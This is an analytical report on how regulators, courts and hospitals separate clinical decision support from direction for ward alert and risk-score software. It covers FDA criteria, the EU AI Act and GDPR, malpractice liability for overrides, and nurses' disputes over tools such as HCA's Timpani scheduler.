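Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but use them in realistic settings and alongside clinicians' actual goals. That seems right, and sensitivity should never become a target. Staff on a ward could score 1.00 by ignoring every alert they disagreed with. A higher score isn't always better either, since a defibrillator should score 0. Staff who knew managers were watching the figure could also report whatever prior view matched what they were about to do, much as some English nurses found a setting to stop the red clock.

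### Questions to ask before launch

1. **What do staff already do for the patients whom the model would flag?** Count their calls, treatments and transfers in silent mode.
2. **Which actions will the alert change, and by how much?** Show it for a random half of flagged patients at first, and calculate the pull on each action chosen in advance.
3. **When a clinician thinks an action is unnecessary, how often does it happen anyway?** Record views before display for a sample of patients, and calculate the sensitivity to judgement.
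4. **Can staff realistically say no?** Time an override during a trial run, and plan to collect reasons for a sample of accepted alerts as well as for those that staff decline.
5. **Will staff still find the patients whom the model misses?** Compare how soon help reaches patients who deteriorate without an alert, on wards that have the model and wards that don't.
6. **How will the hospital know whether the model is still accurate?** Keep the output hidden for a small random group, and check the predictions against what happens to them.
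7. **Do patients do better?** Randomise wards or clinicians, and compare deaths and other outcomes that the alert is supposed to improve.

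## How regulators separate support from direction

A hospital can measure how much an alert changes its staff's decisions only once they are using or testing it. Regulators usually have to judge earlier whether software will support clinicians or direct them. In the United States, they judge mainly by what the maker intends the software to do.

American law treats much medical software as a medical device. Makers of most higher-risk devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them, and must report serious malfunctions afterwards. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Software outside the exemption is still allowed, and may even act without a clinician, as an implanted defibrillator does, but its maker is responsible to the FDA for its safety and effectiveness.

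### Four conditions for an exemption

To qualify, software must meet all four of the criteria below, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces along with the FDA's interpretation.

1. **No images or signals.** The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or general medical information, such as a clinical guideline.
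3. **Support for a professional.** It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to decide about a patient.

Mammography software such as Transpara analyses images, so it fails criterion 1 whether it only assists radiologists, as in Córdoba, or replaces some of their readings, as in the Danish simulation.

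Ward scores can also fail Criterion 1, because the FDA counts repeated measurements from monitoring equipment as a pattern. Vital signs from separate, routine checks generally aren't a pattern, but in one example the FDA treats hourly oxygen and pulse readings as one. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single reading and a continuous stream.

### When a recommendation becomes a directive

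The FDA interprets criterion 3 to mean that software may inform or influence a clinician, but its maker must not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. It also must not give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat is acceptable because the clinician still has to choose.

The FDA's 2022 guidance applied this strictly and expected a list of options. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, points out that a developer seemed to need other options on the list even if only one treatment was suitable.

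The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It now applies what it calls enforcement discretion to software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Such software still fails criterion 3 and is legally a device, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), overstates the change by describing such software as exempt. The FDA could withdraw its enforcement discretion by issuing new guidance, whereas only Congress could remove a statutory exemption.

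A single risk score gets the same treatment, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March. This is slightly odd, because a 12% risk of a heart attack isn't an instruction until someone chooses a threshold and attaches an action to it. The FDA reaches a sensible outcome for these scores, but only by classing a bare number with directives and then promising not to enforce the rules.

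### Enough time to review the advice

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what is known or missing for the individual patient. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report. The decision isn't urgent and the clinician has several options, but the program is still a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training data or the variables behind each recommendation.

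Even a good explanation doesn't help a clinician who has no time to read it. The FDA addressed urgency under criterion 3 in its 2022 guidance. Its 2026 guidance moves urgency to criterion 4, where the agency considers it together with the degree of automation. The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it expects to increase when a clinician must act before she can weigh other information.

The guidance illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products. The table gives four pairs, with the reasons Faruq and Deoras gave in the slides for the March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

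| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device | Why the second product is different |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same events within the next 24 hours | Fails criterion 4: too little time for review |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency | Fails criterion 4: too little time for review |
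| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Fails criterion 4: too little time for review |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Fails criterion 1: analyses a signal |

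The two products in the cardiovascular pair can use the same measurements and give the same kind of number, differing only in time frame. FDA staff said in March that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail criterion 4, but they didn't say how much time a clinician needs. A developer whose model predicts harm 12 or 36 hours ahead therefore can't be sure whether the model meets the criterion.

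### Applying the test to a ward

A deterioration score that automatically pages a team is almost certainly a device under this guidance. The FDA's closest example is software that analyses hourly oxygen and pulse readings, detects signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician. It fails all four criteria. Software that detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alarm fails criteria 3 and 4.

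Stanford's deterioration alert would probably be a device too, although it only prompts a conversation. In the sepsis example, the FDA treats the alarm itself as a specific output that supports an urgent decision. The classification is the same whether or not the nurse may ignore the alarm.

The FDA accepts that some alerts can qualify for the exemption, but its sepsis example has no exception for early ones. A maker could still argue that a sufficiently early warning leaves time for review. Kaiser Permanente's nurses have three hours to assess a patient, and Epic's second sepsis model gave a median of several hours' warning when it was correct. Because that figure is a median, the warning still comes late for many patients.

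CONCERN, the coloured mark based on nurses' documentation, is harder to classify. Clinicians did not have to act on the mark and could double-click it to see the reasons for it, which helps it meet criterion 4. But the mark warns of deterioration, and its maker would have to show that the timing of nurses' entries counts as medical information under criterion 2. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support such information's relevance to care. The FDA might therefore regulate CONCERN even though the system left clinicians free to decide.

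None of the FDA's examples covers a score that sets observation intervals. If an American hospital used software to run the NEWS2 timetable, the software would have a good case for exemption or tolerance for scores from 0 to 4. It would use routine vital signs, any nurse could check the sum, and nobody would need to act at once. "Check again within six hours" is a single instruction, which counts against the software under criterion 3, but the guidance allows reminders about clinicians' orders and now tolerates some single recommendations.

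The case for treating the software as a non-device weakens as the patient gets sicker. A score of 5 leads to hourly checks, and software that analyses those readings begins to resemble the FDA's deterioration example. At 7 points, the software calls for an emergency assessment. Under the guidance, one product can contain both device and non-device functions, so the FDA might regulate the emergency alarm but not the timer for stable patients.

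Comparing these likely results with the test for displacement gives an uncomfortable picture:

| Arrangement | Likely status under the FDA's guidance | Does it displace judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert that starts a discussion | Device | No |
| Deterioration alert that pages a team automatically | Device | Yes, about whether to call |
| Timer for patients who score 0 to 4, with a strict punctuality target | Probably exempt or tolerated | Yes, about when to check |
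| Long-term heart risk that a doctor may consider | Tolerated | No |

The FDA's test is reasonably good at finding software that clinicians won't have time to check, but much less useful for finding software that they can check yet aren't allowed to disagree with.

### Which products have gone through the FDA?

Some makers of ward software have sought authorisation. In 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool from Prenosis, and cleared eCART, one of the six deterioration scores that Edelson and colleagues compared at Yale New Haven.

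Epic's deterioration index and first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Much of that happened before the agency issued its first final guidance on the subject in September 2022. Under the examples in the current guidance, both look like devices when they trigger alerts. However, the guidance only describes the FDA's interpretation and isn't binding. A company can dispute it, and hospitals don't have to switch off a product just because it resembles one of the examples.

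Kaiser and Duke built their own models. Federal rules excuse licensed practitioners from registering as device makers if they make a device solely for use in their own practice, but it is doubtful whether a system of 21 hospitals counts as a practice.

This test may not apply at all to forecasts used to ration care. The Cures Act separately exempts administrative software, including software that determines eligibility for benefits or analyses past claims to predict future use of care. The cost score used to choose patients for extra help fits that description well. UnitedHealth could argue that nH Predict does too. If that argument succeeded, only the coverage rules for insurers would govern its use.

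### The hospital finishes the design

All four criteria depend on the software's intended use, and the main evidence of that is the maker's labelling and marketing. But the hospital often decides who receives a score and what they must do in response. Stanford and RWJBarnabas, for example, use the same index but chose different thresholds and recipients.

A maker might sell a score for doctors to consider on their daily rounds, with a full explanation of how it works. A hospital might then connect the score to a pager and require a nurse to start treatment within 10 minutes. The maker's intended use hasn't changed, but the nurse doesn't have time to read the explanation. A regulator that examined only the product and its labelling would miss the change that mattered most to the nurse.

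Testing before sale can't fully solve this. The guidance says that developers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently. When someone asked in March what evidence would be suitable, the FDA replied that it had no specific recommendations. A developer could record clinicians' opinions before and after they see the output. That would show whether clinicians can disagree with the output in a test, but not whether a charge nurse will let them do so on a ward.

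The FDA could ask makers to state which thresholds, recipients and deadlines they have tested. A hospital that chose a different arrangement would then at least know that the maker's evidence didn't cover it. Makers can't test every workflow, but they could test the few that most customers use.

### What industry objects to

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy made this complaint in April 2024. The statute doesn't mention urgency. It does refer to "recommendations", but critics thought the FDA read too much into the plural when it demanded a list.

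The 2026 revision gives companies much of what they wanted on single recommendations, without conceding the legal argument, but very little on urgency. As Covington observes, moving time pressure from one criterion to another leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical" or explained how to tell when only one recommendation is appropriate. Time pressure does fit better under Criterion 4, because that criterion requires independent review and clinicians need time to do it.

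Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the agency could now cite better evidence, including the pathology experiment in which a countdown increased reliance on the AI. That increase was small, so it supports considering time pressure but doesn't show what cutoff in hours the FDA should set.

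In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA issued the January guidance without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. They add that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA commissioner had presented it as promoting innovation in that field.

The FDA has since asked for comments on a different way to separate support from direction in devices that use generative AI. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the agency's August 2026 discussion paper has a scale with four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. MedTech Dive cites software that provides a risk score as an example of the lowest-risk, non-directive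 level.

The four-level scale is closer to the distinction between a decision aid and a replacement for clinical judgement, because it measures how far the software directs or takes action, not how urgent the decision is. The same deterioration score might be non-directive when it appears on a screen and action-taking when it pages a team. The scale has no legal force for now. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

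The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the levels are too vague. It says the line between non-directive and action-directing software "is not self-evident" and asks for clear criteria with worked examples. The Chamber agrees with the FDA that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. It worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device before assessing its risk.

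One of the Chamber's suggestions would help with the problem of intended use. The Chamber wants the assessment of consequences to follow the actual path from an output to a clinical action, including whether a person reviews the output and how qualified that person is. It presumably hopes this will lower the risk rating of products whose output a clinician reviews, but the change could equally raise the rating of products whose output reaches the patient before any clinician can object.

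### The EU puts duties on hospitals too

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. The duties to ensure human oversight apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it uses AI and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, so most AI-based ward scores should be covered.

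Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider can build these safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to put in place.

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So if the instructions require a clinician to confirm an alert before treatment starts, the hospital can't simply remove that step. This partly closes the gap that intended use leaves in American law.

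The authority requirement is the most relevant to a case like Adam Hart's. If his hospital had been in Europe and the Act's duties had applied, it would have needed someone with the power to disregard the sepsis alert. But it could have given that power to a physician and left the nurse who found the catheter in the same position. The Act also leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so it probably doesn't stop a hospital from requiring a bedside visit after every alert, as long as someone can still decide that the patient needs no treatment.

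None of these oversight duties applies yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

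Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a provider has put even one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many publicly run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Other models that developers rarely update could stay outside the oversight rules for years, though an old, unchanged model isn't obviously safer than a new one.

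The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Device makers wanted a bigger change. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a trade association statement, argues that medical device law already sets rigorous requirements and that a second set adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new technology. The European Parliament supported a single set of rules, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets. The association is now pressing for the change in a revision of the device laws.

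Its complaint about duplicate safety assessments is reasonable. But device law mostly regulates manufacturers, and a product's safety file doesn't cover a hospital's duty to give its overseers real authority. If the EU merges the two sets of rules, it will need to keep that duty.

The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. NEWS2 software that adds up published points and starts a countdown to the next observations would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even in a hospital that punished nurses for late checks. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple statistical model, such as the logistic regression in Epic's index.

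### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whether or not the software counts as AI. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

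(In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify when companies may automate decisions about contracts.)

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that its scores only informed decisions made by others. A hospital would normally make much the same argument about a clinical score, saying that the clinician makes the decision.

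SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, saying the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

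The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender might not know how the score worked.

This reasoning is attractive for healthcare because it can apply even when a person signs the decision. If an insurer's physician ended payment for a nursing home stay almost every time a forecast indicated it, the forecast could count as the decision, whoever signed the letter. Insurance also resembles the original case because it involves a contract and money. A system like the one in Arkansas, where assessors could not change the hours that the algorithm allotted, would be even simpler, because a court wouldn't need the SCHUFA ruling to find the decision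 automated.

The ruling fits less well on a ward, where the hospital often runs the score and treats the patient itself, so the score may never pass to another organisation. For the ruling to apply, the effect on the patient must also be significant. An automatic page that brings a nurse to the bedside is a minor intrusion for most patients, but recalling a woman for cancer tests is more serious. In the Swedish mammography trial, recall was the default for the highest scores, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the radiologist drew strongly on the score.

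A score could matter more when it leads to a patient missing care than when it leads to a patient receiving it. If a patient's score stays below the threshold, no one is paged, and a patient who looks stable may not be checked at night. However, ward staff can usually still call for help or visit the patient, so it is harder to say that the score alone determined what happened.

Courts also have a practical reason to be cautious. If every influential score counted as an automated decision, a hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable law before using one with health data. A confused patient with suspected sepsis can't give that consent. Courts may prefer to treat an emergency alert as a request for someone to make a decision, and reserve the SCHUFA reasoning for scores that determine whether a patient gets a treatment or service.

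If a court did apply the ruling to a clinical score, agreement with the score would be weaker evidence of reliance than it is in lending. A lender may know little about an applicant beyond the file and the score, so near-total agreement strongly suggests reliance, but a nurse has usually seen the patient. Counting how often clinicians followed the score would make the imaginary wards B and C look equally automated, even though ward C's staff would have made the same decisions without it. To show that its staff still made the decisions, ward C's hospital would need records of what they thought before the alert appeared.

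## Who answers for the decision inside a hospital

Records of what staff thought before an alert could also matter if a patient comes to harm and sues, because they may be the only evidence that a nurse formed her own view of the patient.

Suppose a model flags a patient, a nurse gives the drug that the protocol calls for within 30 minutes of an alert, and the drug injures the patient. The vendor decided what the model predicts, a hospital committee bought the model and chose the alert threshold, and someone else wrote the protocol. The patient's record shows only that the nurse gave the drug at 21:10.

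Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their evidence is a union survey and the Scientific American article about Adam Hart, which is thin support for such a broad claim. But American law is also unclear about who is responsible.

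### How malpractice law treats an override

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician with the same training would have done in the same situation. Courts have no separate standard for AI, so they ask whether the care was reasonable, not whether the clinician followed the software's recommendation.

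Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the possible combinations in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The patient is harmed in four of them.

| The software recommended | The clinician | Is the clinician likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which was wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Standard care, which was right | Departed from it | Yes |
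| Unusual care, which was wrong | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual care, which was right | Gave standard care instead | No |

A physician who gives standard care is probably safe from liability in all four cases, whatever the software recommended. The law therefore gives her little reason to follow unusual advice, even when the model is right. This matters less for ward alerts, because checking on a patient who may be getting worse is already standard care.

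Nurses have their own standard of care. A reasonable nurse questions an order or protocol that looks dangerous, and goes to someone more senior if nobody listens. A written protocol helps a nurse's defence but doesn't settle the case, so it might not have protected Hart if he had given the fluids after seeing the catheter.

If a nurse departs from a protocol and turns out to be wrong, a court should judge her by what she knew at the time. Her defence is much stronger if she examined the patient, told a physician and wrote down her reason than if she dismissed the alert without looking.

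Juries may hold a dismissed alert against a clinician. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when the AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too. When participants were told both that the AI had found the bleed and how often it raised false alarms, about half sided with the patient.

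The participants were volunteers who read a short story about a scan, and jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a ward might judge differently. Still, the result suggests that hospitals should keep figures on false alerts to protect their staff. Most patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model don't have sepsis, and a nurse sued for dismissing one alert would want the jury to know that.

Hardly any case law tests these predictions. When Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed court decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they had to reason mostly from cases about older, simpler software. Many malpractice claims also settle, which leaves no opinion for later courts to use. The UnitedHealth lawsuit won't test the predictions either, because the surviving claims concern a contract. Nobody can say with much confidence how an American court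 would treat a nurse who overrode a deterioration score.

### When the hospital or the maker pays

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses but not the many American physicians who work as independent contractors. A nurse therefore seldom pays the damages herself, though she can still lose her job or face her licensing board.

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. A young man broke his leg playing football, his cast was too tight, and he lost the leg. The court held that the jury could find the hospital negligent because its nurses had not checked his circulation often enough or alerted hospital authorities when the physician failed to act. It also let the jury treat the hospital's bylaws and accreditation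 standards as evidence of what it should have done.

The same reasoning could apply to an alert. A patient might argue that the hospital set a threshold without testing it, sent more alerts than its nurses could answer, or kept a model running after staff reported errors. The patient's lawyer can also use the hospital's written rules against it, for example by showing the jury a policy that promises a bedside check within 30 minutes when the ward usually takes two hours.

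Suing the maker is harder. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a maker can argue that it warned the clinicians, who then made their own decision. But such claims can survive. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a badly designed ordering screen had left a surgical patient without the oxygen monitoring his doctor intended. The alleged fault was in the software's settings and layout, and a claim over an alert would be similar.

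The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the maker's position clearer by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the patient's case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume part of it.

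Contracts then divide the cost of claims between the hospital and the vendor. A vendor may cap what it owes the hospital, or require the hospital to cover claims against the vendor. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms. A hospital that accepts a cap agrees to pay the costs above it for errors in a model it may not be able to inspect. The patient is not a party to the contract and can still sue either of them.

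### Six choices that need an owner

Responsibility is easier to trace if the hospital names someone to answer for each part of the integration before launch. The following division is one sensible option.

| Choice | Owner | What the owner should know first |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Clinical head of the service, with ward nurses | How many alerts will be correct, and how many visits they will cause |
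| **Recipient** | Nursing and medical leads of the wards involved | Who has time to respond and authority to act |
| **Deadline** | Author of the protocol | Whether a nurse can examine the patient before it expires |
| **Override rule** | Chief nurse and chief physician together | Who decides at 3 a.m. if a nurse and the protocol disagree |
| **Monitoring** | Safety staff who did not buy or build the model | Outcomes, reasons for overrides, and what happens to patients without alerts |
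| **Withdrawal** | A named executive who can switch the model off the same day | The results that would justify doing so |

The vendor should advise on all six, and in Europe its instructions will bind the hospital once the AI Act's duties apply. But the vendor doesn't know how many nurses will be working on Sunday night. A committee can approve the whole arrangement, but it shouldn't be named as responsible for every part of it, because nurses need a person they can phone.

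The best-known American guidance covers only part of this. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals have a formal structure for overseeing AI, monitor how tools perform after launch, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. It also covers privacy and openness with patients, data security, checks for risk and bias, and staff training.

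The guidance is voluntary and leaves the details to each hospital. A hospital that followed it would probably have assigned responsibility for monitoring, but could still have no rule for when a nurse disagrees with an alert. Antonia Villarruel, dean of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety, ethics, and human care* that many organisations want to adopt AI quickly but may lack clear standards for validation, monitoring or accountability.

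The American Nurses Association goes much further on overrides. According to HIT Consultant, it wants nurses to be "the final authority in all care decisions" and considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability. The demand for final authority can't work if taken literally, because physicians and patients also make care decisions, and two nurses can disagree, as Hart and his charge nurse did. It would be easier to adopt a narrower rule that lets any nurse who gives a clinical reason pause an action triggered by software until a physician has looked at the patient. The hospital would need enough physicians on hand to reach a patient in immediate danger within minutes.

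The demand for explanations also has a legal side. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher quoted by the University of Minnesota, says that nurses who can't understand why an algorithm flagged a patient may find it harder to meet their professional duty to advocate for that patient.

### Asking nurses before the launch

In 2023, UC Davis Health tried the BioButton chest sensor on its bone marrow transplant unit and called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, a nurse who represents the union there, asked about these choices before the launch. The union's contract allowed her to request a formal discussion with managers. She later found the device's alerts too vague.

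Scientific American reports that the nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to answer an alert. Beebe says that managers had few clear answers and that she and her colleagues came across as resistant to technology. The hospital went ahead with the pilot but didn't adopt the sensor.

The contract gave the nurses a meeting but no veto, and only Beebe's account of that meeting is public. But the hospital deserves credit for testing the sensor beside the old monitors and then giving it up, which many hospitals find hard to do after a proud announcement. If the hospital had settled the response time first, it might also have learned from the pilot whether nurses could keep up.

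Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the nurses' association, worries that companies develop clinical tools without nurses and that hospitals then introduce them without letting nurses govern them. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he argues that a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs to involve both nurses who understand the record system and triage nurses who know what it is like when an alert arrives halfway through an assessment.

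Goettl is also enthusiastic about sepsis models. He describes a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm may go off only at 125, while a model can combine the rise with a borderline fever, a nurse's free-text note and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

Other nurses also want these tools. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a model that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who now runs the health system's digital work, says staff use it a lot, partly because the nurse who proposed it trains them. Michelle Collins, dean of nursing at Loyola University, told the Associated Press in the story carried by IBJ that "it would be foolish to turn our back on this completely". In a talk, Rossetti (2026), who leads the CONCERN project, quoted a nurse who welcomed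 AI but thought it shouldn't be "the end all be all".

Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, had doctors but no nurses on his team until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a doctor disagrees. That is too simple as a rule, but nurses do receive most of the alerts.

### What the surveys found

The surveys suggest that few nurses have much influence, though each sponsor has a stake in the subject. The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024. Where automated systems predicted patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% of nurses could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). Of all the nurses surveyed, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

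The 40% is easy to misread because a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to ignore it. Letting staff edit scores would also make it hard to check the model's accuracy. A better question would have been whether staff could change what happened after the model produced a score.

*Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a 2026 survey by Nurse.org, a website for nurses. In it, 19% of respondents thought nurses had a real say when employers chose and introduced AI tools, 40% had no meaningful input, and 41% weren't sure. Only 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care, though another 39% were undecided.

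The recruitment company Incredible Health surveyed 2,240 American nurses for its 2026 report. According to beSpacific's summary, *Annual State of Nursing Report*, 8% had an employer with a clear AI strategy. Among nurses whose employer gave them thoughtful training, 24% saved more than an hour a day with AI, compared with 16% of those without such training. *As AI becomes integral to nursing* (Pearson, 2026) adds that one in five nurses said AI tools had appeared in their work unannounced, and that 46% had received no AI training in the past year.

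McKinsey, a consultancy that advises hospitals, found more optimism in its survey of more than 500 nurses, *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*. Nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier, and nurses strongly believed in the technology's potential. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a nurse can think AI will help her profession and also resent that nobody asked her about the tool on her own ward.

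### The dispute over Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, uses software called Timpani to decide which nurses work which shifts. Timpani affects how many nurses are on the ward to answer alerts, and so whether any of them has time to question one, though it doesn't predict illness itself. HCA Healthcare Today describes it as a rules-based scheduling algorithm that HCA developed with the data company Palantir. El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, reports that HCA says Timpani is now in more than 130 hospitals.

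Wells and Park examine three tools closely: Timpani, the patient-monitoring system Oxevision, and Epic's charting software. They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, then a workshop with about 60 nurses, whose comments they used to refine an inventory of AI tools. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. According to a Chinese news summary, Gelonghui's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在"帮倒忙"* (2026), nurses said that Timpani had scheduled someone for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off, and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

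Wells and Park accept that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. HCA says more sharply that nobody can judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members, and adds that Timpani has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. HCA is right about the sample, but the time managers save isn't evidence against a complaint that a unit is understaffed. One well-documented case would show that the software can produce a dangerous schedule, but the focus groups can't show whether it does so more often than a manager using a spreadsheet.

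The company's own account, HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), is much more positive. It says developers began by asking staff what they needed, and nurses wanted a better mix of experience on each shift. Kalli Lynch, who schedules a neonatal intensive care team in Tennessee, finds the software easy to use. Lenora King, a practical nurse in Florida, took a couple of weeks to get used to it and now values its convenience. Chesaney Leach, a director at Lynch's hospital, has more time for patients and staff. When her team worried about machine errors, she promised to review the schedules herself.

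HCA also reports that Timpani met 98% of requests for a day off. MEDITECH, a health software company, gave the same figure when only nine hospitals used the system, so it may not hold for the 130 that use it now. Even at 98%, some nurses will have good reason to complain. In a hospital where 500 nurses each ask for two days off a month, the software would refuse 20 of the 1,000 requests each month. The figure also doesn't show how many nurses got every day they requested and still worked six shifts in a row.

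The accounts disagree most about who can change the schedule. In MEDITECH's account, a nurse leader reviews the final version. National Nurses United says in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) that Timpani has moved staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. The union also says HCA refused to give nurses more information about its work with Palantir. Wells and Park open their report with a fictional nurse, based on several real ones, who spends a week looking for someone who can override her schedule and finds no one.

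Both accounts could be accurate if managers review the schedules but have little power to add staff. HCA could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how often local managers change a schedule, how long a correction takes, and how often units fall below planned staffing. Complaints have continued. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports concerns about staffing and ignored preferences at several hospitals.

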